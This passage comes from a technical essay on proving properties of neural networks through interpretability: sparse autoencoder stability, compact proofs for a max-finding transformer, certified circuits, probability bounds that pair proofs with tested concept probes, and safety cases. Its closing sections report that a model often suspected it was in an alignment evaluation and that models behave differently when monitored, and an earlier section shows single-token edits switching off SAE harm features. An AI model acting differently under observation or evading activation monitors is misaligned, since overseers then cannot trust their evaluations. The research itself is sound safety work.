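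The same ranges determine whether a harm feature could be active. In GPT-2's original SAE, an average of 8,433 of the 24,576 features are active somewhere in the box. A proof that a given feature stays at zero would fail for about a third of the features, even if no real rewording activates that many.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2's most likely next token changes in 21% of the rewordings that replace a single word. If the model treats two sentences differently, a faithful SAE should show different features. Some rewordings may also change the meaning, since a synonym for one sense of a word can be wrong for another.

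### From single layers to the whole model

Ladner and Althoff verify each layer separately, starting from a box around sampled activations. To verify the whole model, they propose going one block at a time and checking that every possible output of a block lies inside the box assumed for the next. If every block passed this check, the guarantees would cover every combination of synonyms in the starting set.

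They have not achieved this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box they used is about five times too small to contain what the previous block could produce. A larger box gives a much weaker guarantee. In the fixed-size tests, going from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the retrained SAE's certified gap from 95 to about 18,100. They also suggest using more computation to tighten the bounds, or retraining the language model so that rewording changes its activations less.

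### A faithful SAE can lack the feature

An SAE can reconstruct every activation vector exactly and still have no feature that detects a given concept. For example, an SAE could have two features for each activation h_i, max(0, h_i) and max(0, −h_i). Subtracting the second from the first gives h_i, so the reconstruction is exact and δ is zero. But in the earlier example, where the concept is present when a and b agree, none of this SAE's four features detects it. Similarly, a transcoder that exactly copies the MLP is perfectly faithful but no easier to interpret than the original.

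Neither example is sparse, but sparsity doesn't guarantee the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations in a 100-dimensional space by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

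The SAEs found almost only the most common directions, because a rare direction contributes little to the average reconstruction error. Many dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text, so SAEs could easily miss their features. Real activations may be easier to decompose than these artificial ones, but nobody has a list of their true directions to check against.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a faithful stand-in can lack an unsafe feature. They suggest that if the gap between the stand-in and the model stays large despite training, this is a sign of too few features. That may be true, but a small gap doesn't indicate that the list of features is complete.

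### Repeated training gives different features

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and when nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

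Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so the list from any single SAE probably omits meaningful features. A proof that "no harmful feature is active" could therefore succeed with one SAE and fail with another that is an equally valid description of the model. The overlap between SAEs increased with more training and decreased with more features. An older design, which penalises the total activity of the features, was more stable than TopK.

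*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a less pessimistic account. In its experiments, the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Groups of unstable features reflected the same low-dimensional subspaces each time, but each SAE divided each subspace into different directions. A specification could then limit the activations' component in the whole subspace, which wouldn't depend on which directions an SAE learned. Someone would still have to establish what the subspace represents.

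### When the label is wrong or too broad

A high label score is also weaker evidence than it appears that a feature matches the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. To score the labels of 100 features per SAE, they asked a language model to predict from each label which tokens in a text would activate the feature. In many settings, especially for larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell close to chance.

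A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find an accurate feature for "small" or "tasks" in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found more abstract features in the trained models, particularly in later layers, but the scores didn't reflect this. A good score therefore shows that a label fits the feature's activity, not that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. They don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

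Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison by restricting the SAE instead of the model. SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. But in the best-performing baseline, each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Training could therefore still add a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction, which is enough to detect a concept quite well.

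Some published labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples, chosen to show the advantages of a new labelling method. One feature was labelled as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. It responded to the programming language Dart. Another was labelled as detecting third-person singular verbs but detected the word "Hates" in film titles. If a feature were mislabelled "harmful requests" in this way, a valid proof that it stays at zero would not be about harmful requests.

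Labels based on the strongest examples can also be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge activates mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. These false positives only make a proof harder, but a feature can also stay inactive when its concept is present.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature they tested in a sparse autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate the feature, without a label, and had it write 10 similar ones. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. In a sample of the new texts,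 human raters judged 79% of those that failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

Most features passed this test, but it covers only the easier ones. Tian and colleagues left out features that were too rare or that stopped responding when the text was shortened, which removed 79% of features for SAEs of this size. Larger SAEs also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active instead. A general feature for harmful requests might likewise stay at zero for a phishing request that has a feature of its own. The specification would then have to find and cover all the specific features too.

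### Concept readings under small changes to the text

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested real text instead of points in a box. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the active features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. None of the individually tracked features switched on or off, so a specification about one strong feature may be more stable than the overlap figures suggest.

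Deliberately chosen changes were much more effective. In one set of tests on harmful requests, Li and colleagues could deactivate about 90% of the features they targeted by altering a single token. A linear probe on the model's activations still recognised such requests almost as well as before. Across all the models and concepts they tested, the probe's miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The activations therefore still contained the harmful content when the SAE features no longer showed it.

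When people can label the concept, this favours basing a specification on a probe rather than an SAE feature. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the changes were designed to alter the SAE's features and not the probe's score. An attacker who knew about the probe would target it instead.

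## Using an interpretation to shorten a proof about outputs

Researchers can avoid relying on feature labels by specifying only inputs and outputs and using their understanding of the internals only to find a shorter proof. Gopinath and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used an activation pattern as an intermediate step in a proof about aircraft advisories. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) built a method on this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

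### A transformer that returns the largest number

Small transformers were trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. The transformers' average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences is 99.92%.

The specification is that the network's accuracy on uniformly random sequences is at least b. A proof combines a program, which computes a number from the network's weights, with a mathematical argument that, for every network with this architecture, the number never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network gives b, and Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

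The simplest program runs the network on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. To find a program that needs fewer operations, the researchers studied how the network works. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, so 41 gets about 480 times as much weight as 36. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

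### From 16.8 million sequences to triples of numbers

The first shortcut needs little of this understanding. Pick a wrong answer, and let v_i be the lead over the right answer that it gets when the head attends only to the number at position i. Let a_i be the attention score at that position and c the lead that comes from the direct path. The wrong answer's total lead is

c + Σ e^(a_i) v_i / Σ e^(a_i).

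The network is correct if this is negative for every wrong answer. Multiplying by the positive denominator turns the condition into Σ e^(a_i)(v_i + c) < 0, where the sum has one term per position.

Take the sequence (5, 17, 40, 12), where 40 is the largest number and 12 the last. If we replace both 5 and 17 with whichever of them contributes more to the sum, the sum can only rise. So if the network is right about (5, 5, 40, 12) and (17, 17, 40, 12), it is also right about the original sequence. The program therefore has to check only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. (This leaves out the small effect of position, for which the proof assumes the worst order.)

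The work now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so this is called the "cubic" proof. Shorter proofs don't go through all triples. Since small numbers get little attention, the program can assume the worst effect any number well below the maximum could have, instead of trying each one. The program counts a sequence as wrong if another number comes too close to the maximum.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
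|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses under five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times less computation than the cubic proof but loses 25 points.

### Why a wrong interpretation can't make the bound false

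The averaging trick shows most clearly what the interpretation contributes. Suppose we need a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can't afford to try all combinations of x, y and z. Minimising f and g separately is valid but may use a different y in each. For any function h(y), it is also true that

min (f + g) ≥ min (h + g) + min (f − h).

Let y range from 0 to 10, with f = y and g = −y, so the true minimum of f + g is 0. Someone who understands that f depends mainly on y would choose h = y, which gives a bound of 0. Choosing h = 0 is the same as minimising f and g separately, and gives −10. Choosing h = −y, which gets the relationship backwards, gives −20. All three bounds are correct, and getting the relationship backwards only makes the last one weaker.

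The same holds for the whole method, because the mathematical argument covers every network with the same architecture, including those that work differently. If Gross and colleagues had misinterpreted the attention head, their program would have returned a lower number. Audi's solver, however, would have returned the same proof even if the engineers had misjudged what their characterizer detects, and readers would have drawn a false conclusion about bends in the road.

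The bound could still be false for ordinary reasons, such as a bug in the program or rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work.

### 102 strategies on 151 networks

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They ran them on 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds, then on 604 more networks, most of which took 5, 10 or 20 numbers as input. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof established an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

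Random testing would give a higher figure with far less effort. Sampling put the estimated average accuracy of these networks at 99.5%, and 10,000 random sequences would be enough to show with high confidence that a network this accurate exceeds 99%. The proof adds certainty. It also divides the sequences into groups and bounds the accuracy on each, so it gives a bound even if someone deliberately chooses sequences from the groups where the network does worst.

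Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of one kind, the bound was tighter when the interpretation was more accurate. Many of the shorter proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. These proofs could establish higher accuracy for networks that fit the pattern more closely. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, how closely a network fit the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation between networks.

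Across all strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox. More understanding allows a more compressed description of the network, and compression usually loses some information.

The evidence that understanding shortens proofs is weaker. "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" measures understanding by how many free parameters a proof leaves unexplained, which is about 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² to 2¹³ for the others. Nearly all of the difference is therefore between brute force and the other proofs.

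*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. A good explanation should lead to a proof that is both short and tight. A tight bound alone is not evidence of a good explanation, because brute force gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the network.

### Small errors without structure

The main obstacle was the part of the attention scores left over after describing the main pattern. The scores come from multiplying four matrices. Once the dominant patterns are removed, each matrix looks like noise, and so does their product. The product is small, but the program has to establish this without multiplying the matrices, because the shorter proof is meant to avoid that multiplication.

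The table shows several upper bounds on how much this remainder could change the difference between two scores in one of the networks. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next.

| Method | Largest possible change | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best method found without multiplying all four | 5.67 | 0.8 |
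| Multiply the largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Fastest version of the best method | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The remainder can't actually make the head attend more to 40 than to 41, but a proof that uses the bound of 97 has to allow for the head attending more to 27 than to 40. Switching to that proof reduced the proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. The last bound is useless, since no two numbers in the vocabulary differ by more than 63.

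The same thing happens whenever many small errors combine. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for a sum of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will be worse in deeper networks, because each layer adds errors and can enlarge earlier ones. As one remedy, they suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

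### The property needs a formula

The method requires a task defined exactly enough for a program to determine the right answer for every possible input, such as finding the largest of four numbers. It can't bound how accurately a network detects right-hand bends over all camera images, because "right-hand bend" has no such definition for images. A finite set of labelled photographs could be used instead, but a proof about accuracy on that set would only establish what running the network on it would show.

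The method could still help prove properties that people can already state, such as those of ACAS Xu, or a requirement that a language model never output a particular string. The difficulty with these properties is the amount of computation the proof requires, which a good interpretation might reduce.

### Proofs built from crosscoder features

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that later handwritten proofs gave useful bounds for small networks trained on modular addition and other group operations. The paper proposes a way to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses a single list of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once.

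Let u be the feature values for an input, and let D_l u be the crosscoder's reconstruction of layer l. If the reconstruction error at the previous layer is at most ε_(l−1), and layer l can enlarge a difference by at most a factor K_l, then

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_(l−1) + ‖f_l(D_(l−1) u) − D_l u‖,

where f_l is the layer's own computation. The last term is the new error at this layer. Applying the formula layer by layer bounds the difference between the network's final activations and the crosscoder's version of them, and therefore bounds the network's loss.

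A mislabelled feature doesn't affect this proof, since the proof doesn't use the labels. A poor crosscoder only makes ε larger. But the errors still compound as before. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1, an initial error of 0.1 grows to 3.1 after four layers and to about 205 after ten.

Interactions between features add to the new error at each layer. Suppose one feature adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 1. Alone, the first gives an output of 1 and the second an output of 0. Together they give 0, so adding their separate effects overstates the output by 1. Since checking every combination of features would take too long, the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the absolute size of all the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for TinyStories-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's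 stories, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total, so the error term includes the other 70%.

The researchers then penalised this error while training the crosscoder. The strongest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. Some computations may not allow such a high share. In a network trained on modular addition, where each neuron combines a sine and a cosine, reconstruction broke down once the share passed 60%.

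Even so, the bounds are useful only within a single MLP layer and are too loose to prove anything about the whole model. The method also doesn't yet cover attention or layer normalisation (the rescaling step between layers). The researchers trained penalised crosscoders on models with up to a billion parameters, which shows that the penalty works on models of that size but not that a proof would.

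### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad and colleagues also prove statements about outputs, but the interpretation is part of what they prove. They show that a circuit, a small part of the network, gives nearly the same output as the whole. To find the circuit, they remove one component at a time and put it back if α,β-CROWN can't prove that the outputs still agree within a tolerance. Geng and colleagues used a similar procedure on activation patterns.

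They do this with two checks. The first varies the input over a small region around three images while the removed components output zero. The second keeps the three images fixed while the removed components take any values that inputs in the region can produce. The table gives average circuit sizes, and its last column shows how often circuits found by ordinary sampling passed the first check.

| Dataset | Whole network | Proved circuit, first check | Proved circuit, second check | Sampled circuits that passed |
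|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 19.2 | 65.6 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 17.0 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 34.3 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 6.8 | 5.4 | 9.5% |

A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Sampling found a circuit in under a second on average, but the proved circuits took between 3 and 90 minutes.

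The low pass rates are a good reason not to trust circuits tested only on samples. The proved circuits are less impressive as explanations, especially for CIFAR-10 under the second check, where the circuit contains 91% of the filters. That check is also more realistic, because a component that always outputs zero may never occur in normal use.

Removing one component at a time can also stop too early. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit, though removing both would not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit passes both checks at once over suitable regions and if the components' possible values can occur in any combination. Real networks are unlikely to meet the second condition exactly. In the earlier example with activations x and 3x, the value of each activation determines the value of the other.

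A proved circuit could in principle shorten later proofs. If, throughout the region, each of the circuit's scores is within δ of the network's and the circuit's top class leads by more than 2δ, the network must choose the same class. But proving the agreement already requires analysing the whole network, so this saves work only if one proves many properties over the same region.

### Attention heads in GPT-2

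In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with larger models by proving narrower statements. One such statement is that an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the input vectors change slightly. This is a property of the internals, but it has an exact definition, so it needs no concept link.

They tested two heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) that earlier researchers had labelled "duplicate-token heads" because they attend to an earlier copy of the current word. With the smallest changes, they could prove for all 60 test sentences that the first head's attention does not shift, but could prove this for only one sentence in the second head. Ordinary inspection already gave some sign of this difference, although they describe it as invisible when inspecting single inputs. In the unaltered sentences, the first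 head attended to the duplicate in all 60 and the second in only 36.

The regions cover only changes smaller than 4% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the result does not cover replacing a word. For layers after the first, Zhang and colleagues also estimate part of the approximation error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, so those results are closer to careful tests than proofs. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases.

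## Combining a proved activation property with a tested concept link

Compact proofs don't need a concept link because their specifications involve only exactly defined quantities. But a guarantee about right-hand bends or harmful requests has to combine a proof over activations with test results about what the activations mean. Elementary probability is enough to combine them.

### When the concept score is the condition

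Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every activation vector in a region A, the output is acceptable whenever the concept score reaches its threshold. Now take a random input from those the network meets in use, and suppose that it contains the concept but gets a bad output. If its activations lie in A, the score must be below the threshold, because otherwise the proof would rule out the bad output. So either the activations lie outside A or the probe has missed the concept. This gives the condition bound:

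P(concept present and bad output) ≤ P(activations outside A) + P(concept present but not read).

The last term is the miss probability, which Cheng and colleagues call γ. It is a share of all inputs, unlike the miss rate. Their guarantee of 1 − γ is the special case in which no activations leave the region. The bound holds even if the two events on the right are dependent, because the probability that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

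As before, let 1% of images show a right-hand bend, and let the characterizer miss a tenth of these. Let 0.62% of images fall outside the region, which was the rate of false warnings on Cheng's race track. The bound is then 0.1% + 0.62% = 0.72% of all images. Because only 1% of images show a right-hand bend, the car could steer far left at up to 72% of these bends without exceeding the bound.

Most of the 0.62% comes from images without a bend, which can't violate the property. The argument still works if we replace the region term with P(concept present and activations outside A). If activations fall outside A as often for images of bends as for other images, this term is 0.0062%, and the bound drops to about 0.106% of images, or 10.6% of bends. But sharp bends may be rare in the training data, and their activations may fall outside A more often, so engineers would have to measure the rate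 on labelled images of bends.

A run-time monitor can handle the region term, because a program can check whether activations lie in A. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) divide the problem similarly for autonomous aircraft. They leave the perception network out of the safety proof and compute the weakest assumption about its outputs under which the whole system is safe. A monitor can then check that assumption while the system runs. A monitor can't check the miss term this way, because a program that recognised the missed bends would be a better characterizer.

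The condition bound also applies when a specification's domain is a region of harmful activations. A miss is then a harmful exchange whose activations fall outside the region. The single box that Kezins and colleagues built for Llama captured only 23% of held-out harmful exchanges, so even if every point in the box had passed, the combined guarantee would have allowed the classifier to miss up to 77% of such exchanges. When they ran the classifier on 100 harmful exchanges, it missed none.

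### What the proof adds to a direct test

Anyone with labelled random inputs can skip the proof and count how often the concept is present and the output is bad. The proof rules out such failures except on misses and inputs outside the region, so the direct count is never higher than the combined one. For one fixed network and one fixed property, a direct test on the same inputs therefore always gives a bound at least as tight.

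The proof is more useful when the properties or the head change after the test. The probability that the characterizer misses a bend doesn't depend on which property the engineers want to prove, so they can measure it once and then prove fifty properties of right-hand bends, including some they thought of only after seeing the test results. They can also replace the head and prove the properties again, as long as the lower layers and the characterizer stay the same. With direct tests, they would need new labelled images each time, or a statistical correction for reusing the old ones. FARE's fairness bound has the same advantage because it also covers classifiers trained later.

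### When the proof shows that a score stays low

Now suppose a verifier has proved that a deception probe stays below its threshold for every input in a set B. Any input in B that contains deception is then a miss, so P(concept present and input in B) is at most the miss probability. Dividing by P(B) gives the absence bound:

P(concept present given B) ≤ P(concept present but not read) / P(B).

With a miss probability of 0.1% and P(B) = 1%, the bound is 10%. Of 100,000 inputs, 1,000 lie in B and 100 are misses, and all 100 could lie in B without contradicting the proof. Misses are likely to be somewhat concentrated in B, because B contains only inputs with low scores.

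A 10% bound on how often a concept occurs in B can be higher than the concept's frequency over all inputs. If the concept occurs in a share p of all inputs and the probe's miss rate on those inputs is m, the bound is mp/P(B), which is below p only when m is smaller than P(B). If deception occurs in 2% of inputs, a miss probability of 0.1% over all inputs means a miss rate of 5% on deceptive ones. The 10% bound then allows deception to be five times as common in B as overall. The combined result would show that deception is rarer in B than overall only if B contained more than 5% of all inputs.

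The regions in local verification are far smaller than that. In the study behind the safeNLP benchmark, only 10 of 11,209 reworded medical queries (0.09%) fell into any of the smallest cubes. With a miss probability of 0.1%, the absence bound for all these cubes together is 112%, which rules nothing out. A box around a single photograph contains an even smaller share of new camera images. If that share were one in a billion, the miss probability would have to be below one in a billion for the bound to be under 100%.

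For such a box, a person can see that the photograph shows no pedestrian, and slight changes to the pixels won't add one. Because that judgement doesn't need the probe, a proof that the probe's score stays low throughout the box is evidence only that the probe is stable.

### How many labelled cases a test needs

If the miss probability is q, the chance that n random cases contain no miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 random cases contain no miss, the miss probability is therefore at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. One miss raises the bound to 0.16% and two raise it to 0.21%. The cases must not be used to train the probe or choose its threshold.

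Even if the miss rate is at most 0.1%, a network could miss the concept 10,000 times in ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take about 30 million labelled cases with no misses.

Random cases are a poor test for rare concepts. If one input in 10,000 contains the concept, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 3,000 has no example of it. A probe that never fires would then pass. The bound of 0.1% is still valid, but it is ten times the frequency of the concept.

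The remedy is to collect inputs that contain the concept and measure how often the link misses it. Zero misses among 300 such inputs would bound the miss rate at about 1%. If the concept appears in one of every 10,000 uses, the probability of a miss in any given use is then at most about one in a million, or 10 misses in ten million uses. Kezins and colleagues held out only 100 harmful exchanges, and zero misses among those would bound the miss rate at about 3%.

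This calculation requires a good estimate of the concept's frequency, and the collected examples must resemble those that occur in use. The second requirement is hard to meet because people find rare examples by searching, which tends to turn up the obvious ones. If they search with the probe, they can't find any of its misses. If the people labeling the examples miss the same subtle cases as the probe, the test counts the probe's errors as correct.

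### When the test result no longer applies

A proof about fixed weights stays true however people use the network, but the miss probability can become outdated, as γ did in the mountain road example.

If no kind of input becomes more than five times as common as it was in the test, the miss probability can rise at most fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%. This limit doesn't apply if the new inputs include kinds that never occurred in the test population. To account for this problem, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate for sparse autoencoders includes a term that measures how poorly the features found in the calibration data match those in new inputs. A large mismatch would be a reason to repeat the test, though one can't tell from the features alone how many of the new inputs the probe misses.

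Retraining part of the network can invalidate the proof or the test without affecting the other. If engineers retrain only the lower layers and leave the head and the characterizer unchanged, the proof remains valid because it covers every vector in the region, whichever lower layers produce it. But they have to test the characterizer again, because the retrained layers may now represent a right-hand bend with activations that it classifies as a straight road. If they retrain only the head, they have to redo the proof but not the test.

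Testing a language model may change what the test measures. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. If a model's activations also differ when it suspects a test, a deception probe's miss rate in staged conversations may not apply to real ones. Labelling a random sample of real conversations would avoid this problem, but deception may be too rare or too well hidden for the labellers to find.

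Concept readings can also fail when someone optimises inputs or weights against them.

### The ten cases compared

The table lists what researchers proved in each case and how well anyone has tested the concept link. Some of the tests come from later studies of similar models.

| Case | What the proof establishes | Set it covers | Test of the concept link | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi's steering network (Cheng and colleagues) | No steering to the far left when the characterizer detects a right-hand bend | Region around training activations | Labelled images from one motorway | No figure published |
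| Concepts from captions (Mangal and colleagues) | One concept outscores another whenever the classifier predicts a class | Boxes that each hold one known image | Ranking of images by attribute, in another study | Area under the ROC curve about 0.8 |
| Concept bottlenecks (Koh and colleagues) | No published proof, though rules on a small head are easy to check | All possible concept scores | Attribute labels shared by a whole bird species | About 3% of scores wrong |
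| Activation patterns (Geng and colleagues) | The network outputs "1" | Every pixel array that follows the pattern | Test images of the digit 1 | 16% don't follow the pattern |
| Guardrail classifiers (Kezins and colleagues) | No set of boxes passed | Boxes around harmful activations | 100 held-out harmful exchanges | 17% outside the single box for GPT-2, 77% for Llama |
| Steering with barriers (Tran and colleagues) | All limits hold if the merged limit holds | All hidden states | A language model's judgement of responses to attacks | 0–1.3% harmful under standard attacks, 1.6–53% under an adaptive one |
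| Linear erasure (Belrose and colleagues) | No linear predictor has a lower convex loss than a constant guess | Data used to fit the erasure | Nonlinear probes on new faces, in another study | Area under the ROC curve 0.86–0.90 |
| Fair representations (Ruoss and colleagues; FARE) | Similar people get the same decision; a limit on the parity gap | All records similar to one person's; the sampled population | None needed, because the records state the attribute | None measured |
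| Sparse autoencoders (Ladner and Althoff) | The reconstruction error is at most δ | Boxes around activations of reworded sentences | New texts similar to those that activate a feature, in another study | 6% of well-labelled features active on half of the texts or fewer |
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | Accuracy is at least b | All 16.8 million sequences | None needed, because the task has a formula | None |

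Only the activation pattern for the digit 1 has published figures for everything the condition bound requires. The proof covers every pixel array that follows the pattern, so the region term is zero. Of 10,000 test images, 176 show a 1 but don't follow the pattern. Together, the proof and the test establish with 95% confidence that, among images like those in the test set, at most about 2% show a 1 that the network labels as another digit. This bound is loose, since only about 11% of the images show a 1 at all. Counting the network's mistakes directly would almost certainly give a much lower figure.

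In most of these cases, the proofs that take the least computation rely most on the concept link. Kezins and colleagues needed only one pass through the coordinates because they verified only the head, not the lower layers. Gross and colleagues needed no concept link, but had to account for every part of a very small network. The fairness proofs are an exception, because the protected attribute is already in the records and the encoders are simple enough to analyse.

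The last column of the table mixes several kinds of error, so its figures can't be used to rank the methods. A probe's miss rate can be used directly in the condition bound, but an area under the ROC curve can't, because it averages over all thresholds and a specification uses only one. The harmful response rates for steering measure the final behaviour, which is close to what users care about, but they depend on which attacks the researchers tried.

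### The dispute over mixed guarantees

People disagree about whether a proof that depends on a tested assumption should be called a guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

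Their specification concerns states of the world instead of activations, so it doesn't need a probe to identify a harmful request inside the network. Instead of testing the concept link, one has to test whether the world model is accurate. An advantage is that people can examine a world model's assumptions and compare its predictions with events. But for most uses of a language model, nobody has a world model detailed enough to prove anything important, whereas training a probe takes only some labelled examples.

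Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can give strong guarantees about symbol systems, such as computer programs, but not about the physical world, where models are approximate and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. The condition bound partly answers this objection because it includes the characterizer's errors as a separate term. But that term is estimated from a sample and applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Dickson's objection therefore still holds for the concept link, which needs testing even when the activation property has been proved. A bound of 0.1% is also far too weak where a single failure could be catastrophic.

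A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and different parts of it can rest on proofs, experiments or expert judgement. A proved activation property would be one claim, and the accuracy of the probe would be another, with its own evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an argument of this kind, though without a formal proof. Its case on misalignment consists of eight claims, several with a stated likelihood. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. The report supports this with four weaker claims, each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on evidence such as experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment.

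Several moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two checks that each miss 10% of problems will together miss 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they miss the same problems. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken every line of evidence that relies on tests. The condition bound doesn't require independence because it adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, but this means its total can never be lower than its largest term.

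Interest in monitoring activations has grown because other kinds of monitoring are becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic is concerned partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may have less information.

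Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating a model's activations into text. According to Lindsey, its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement concerns tools more complicated than a linear probe, and it doesn't rule out using them alongside other safeguards. It is still relevant to activation-level specifications because Anthropic has full access to its own models and strong reasons to want such monitors, yet doesn't rely on them as its main defence.

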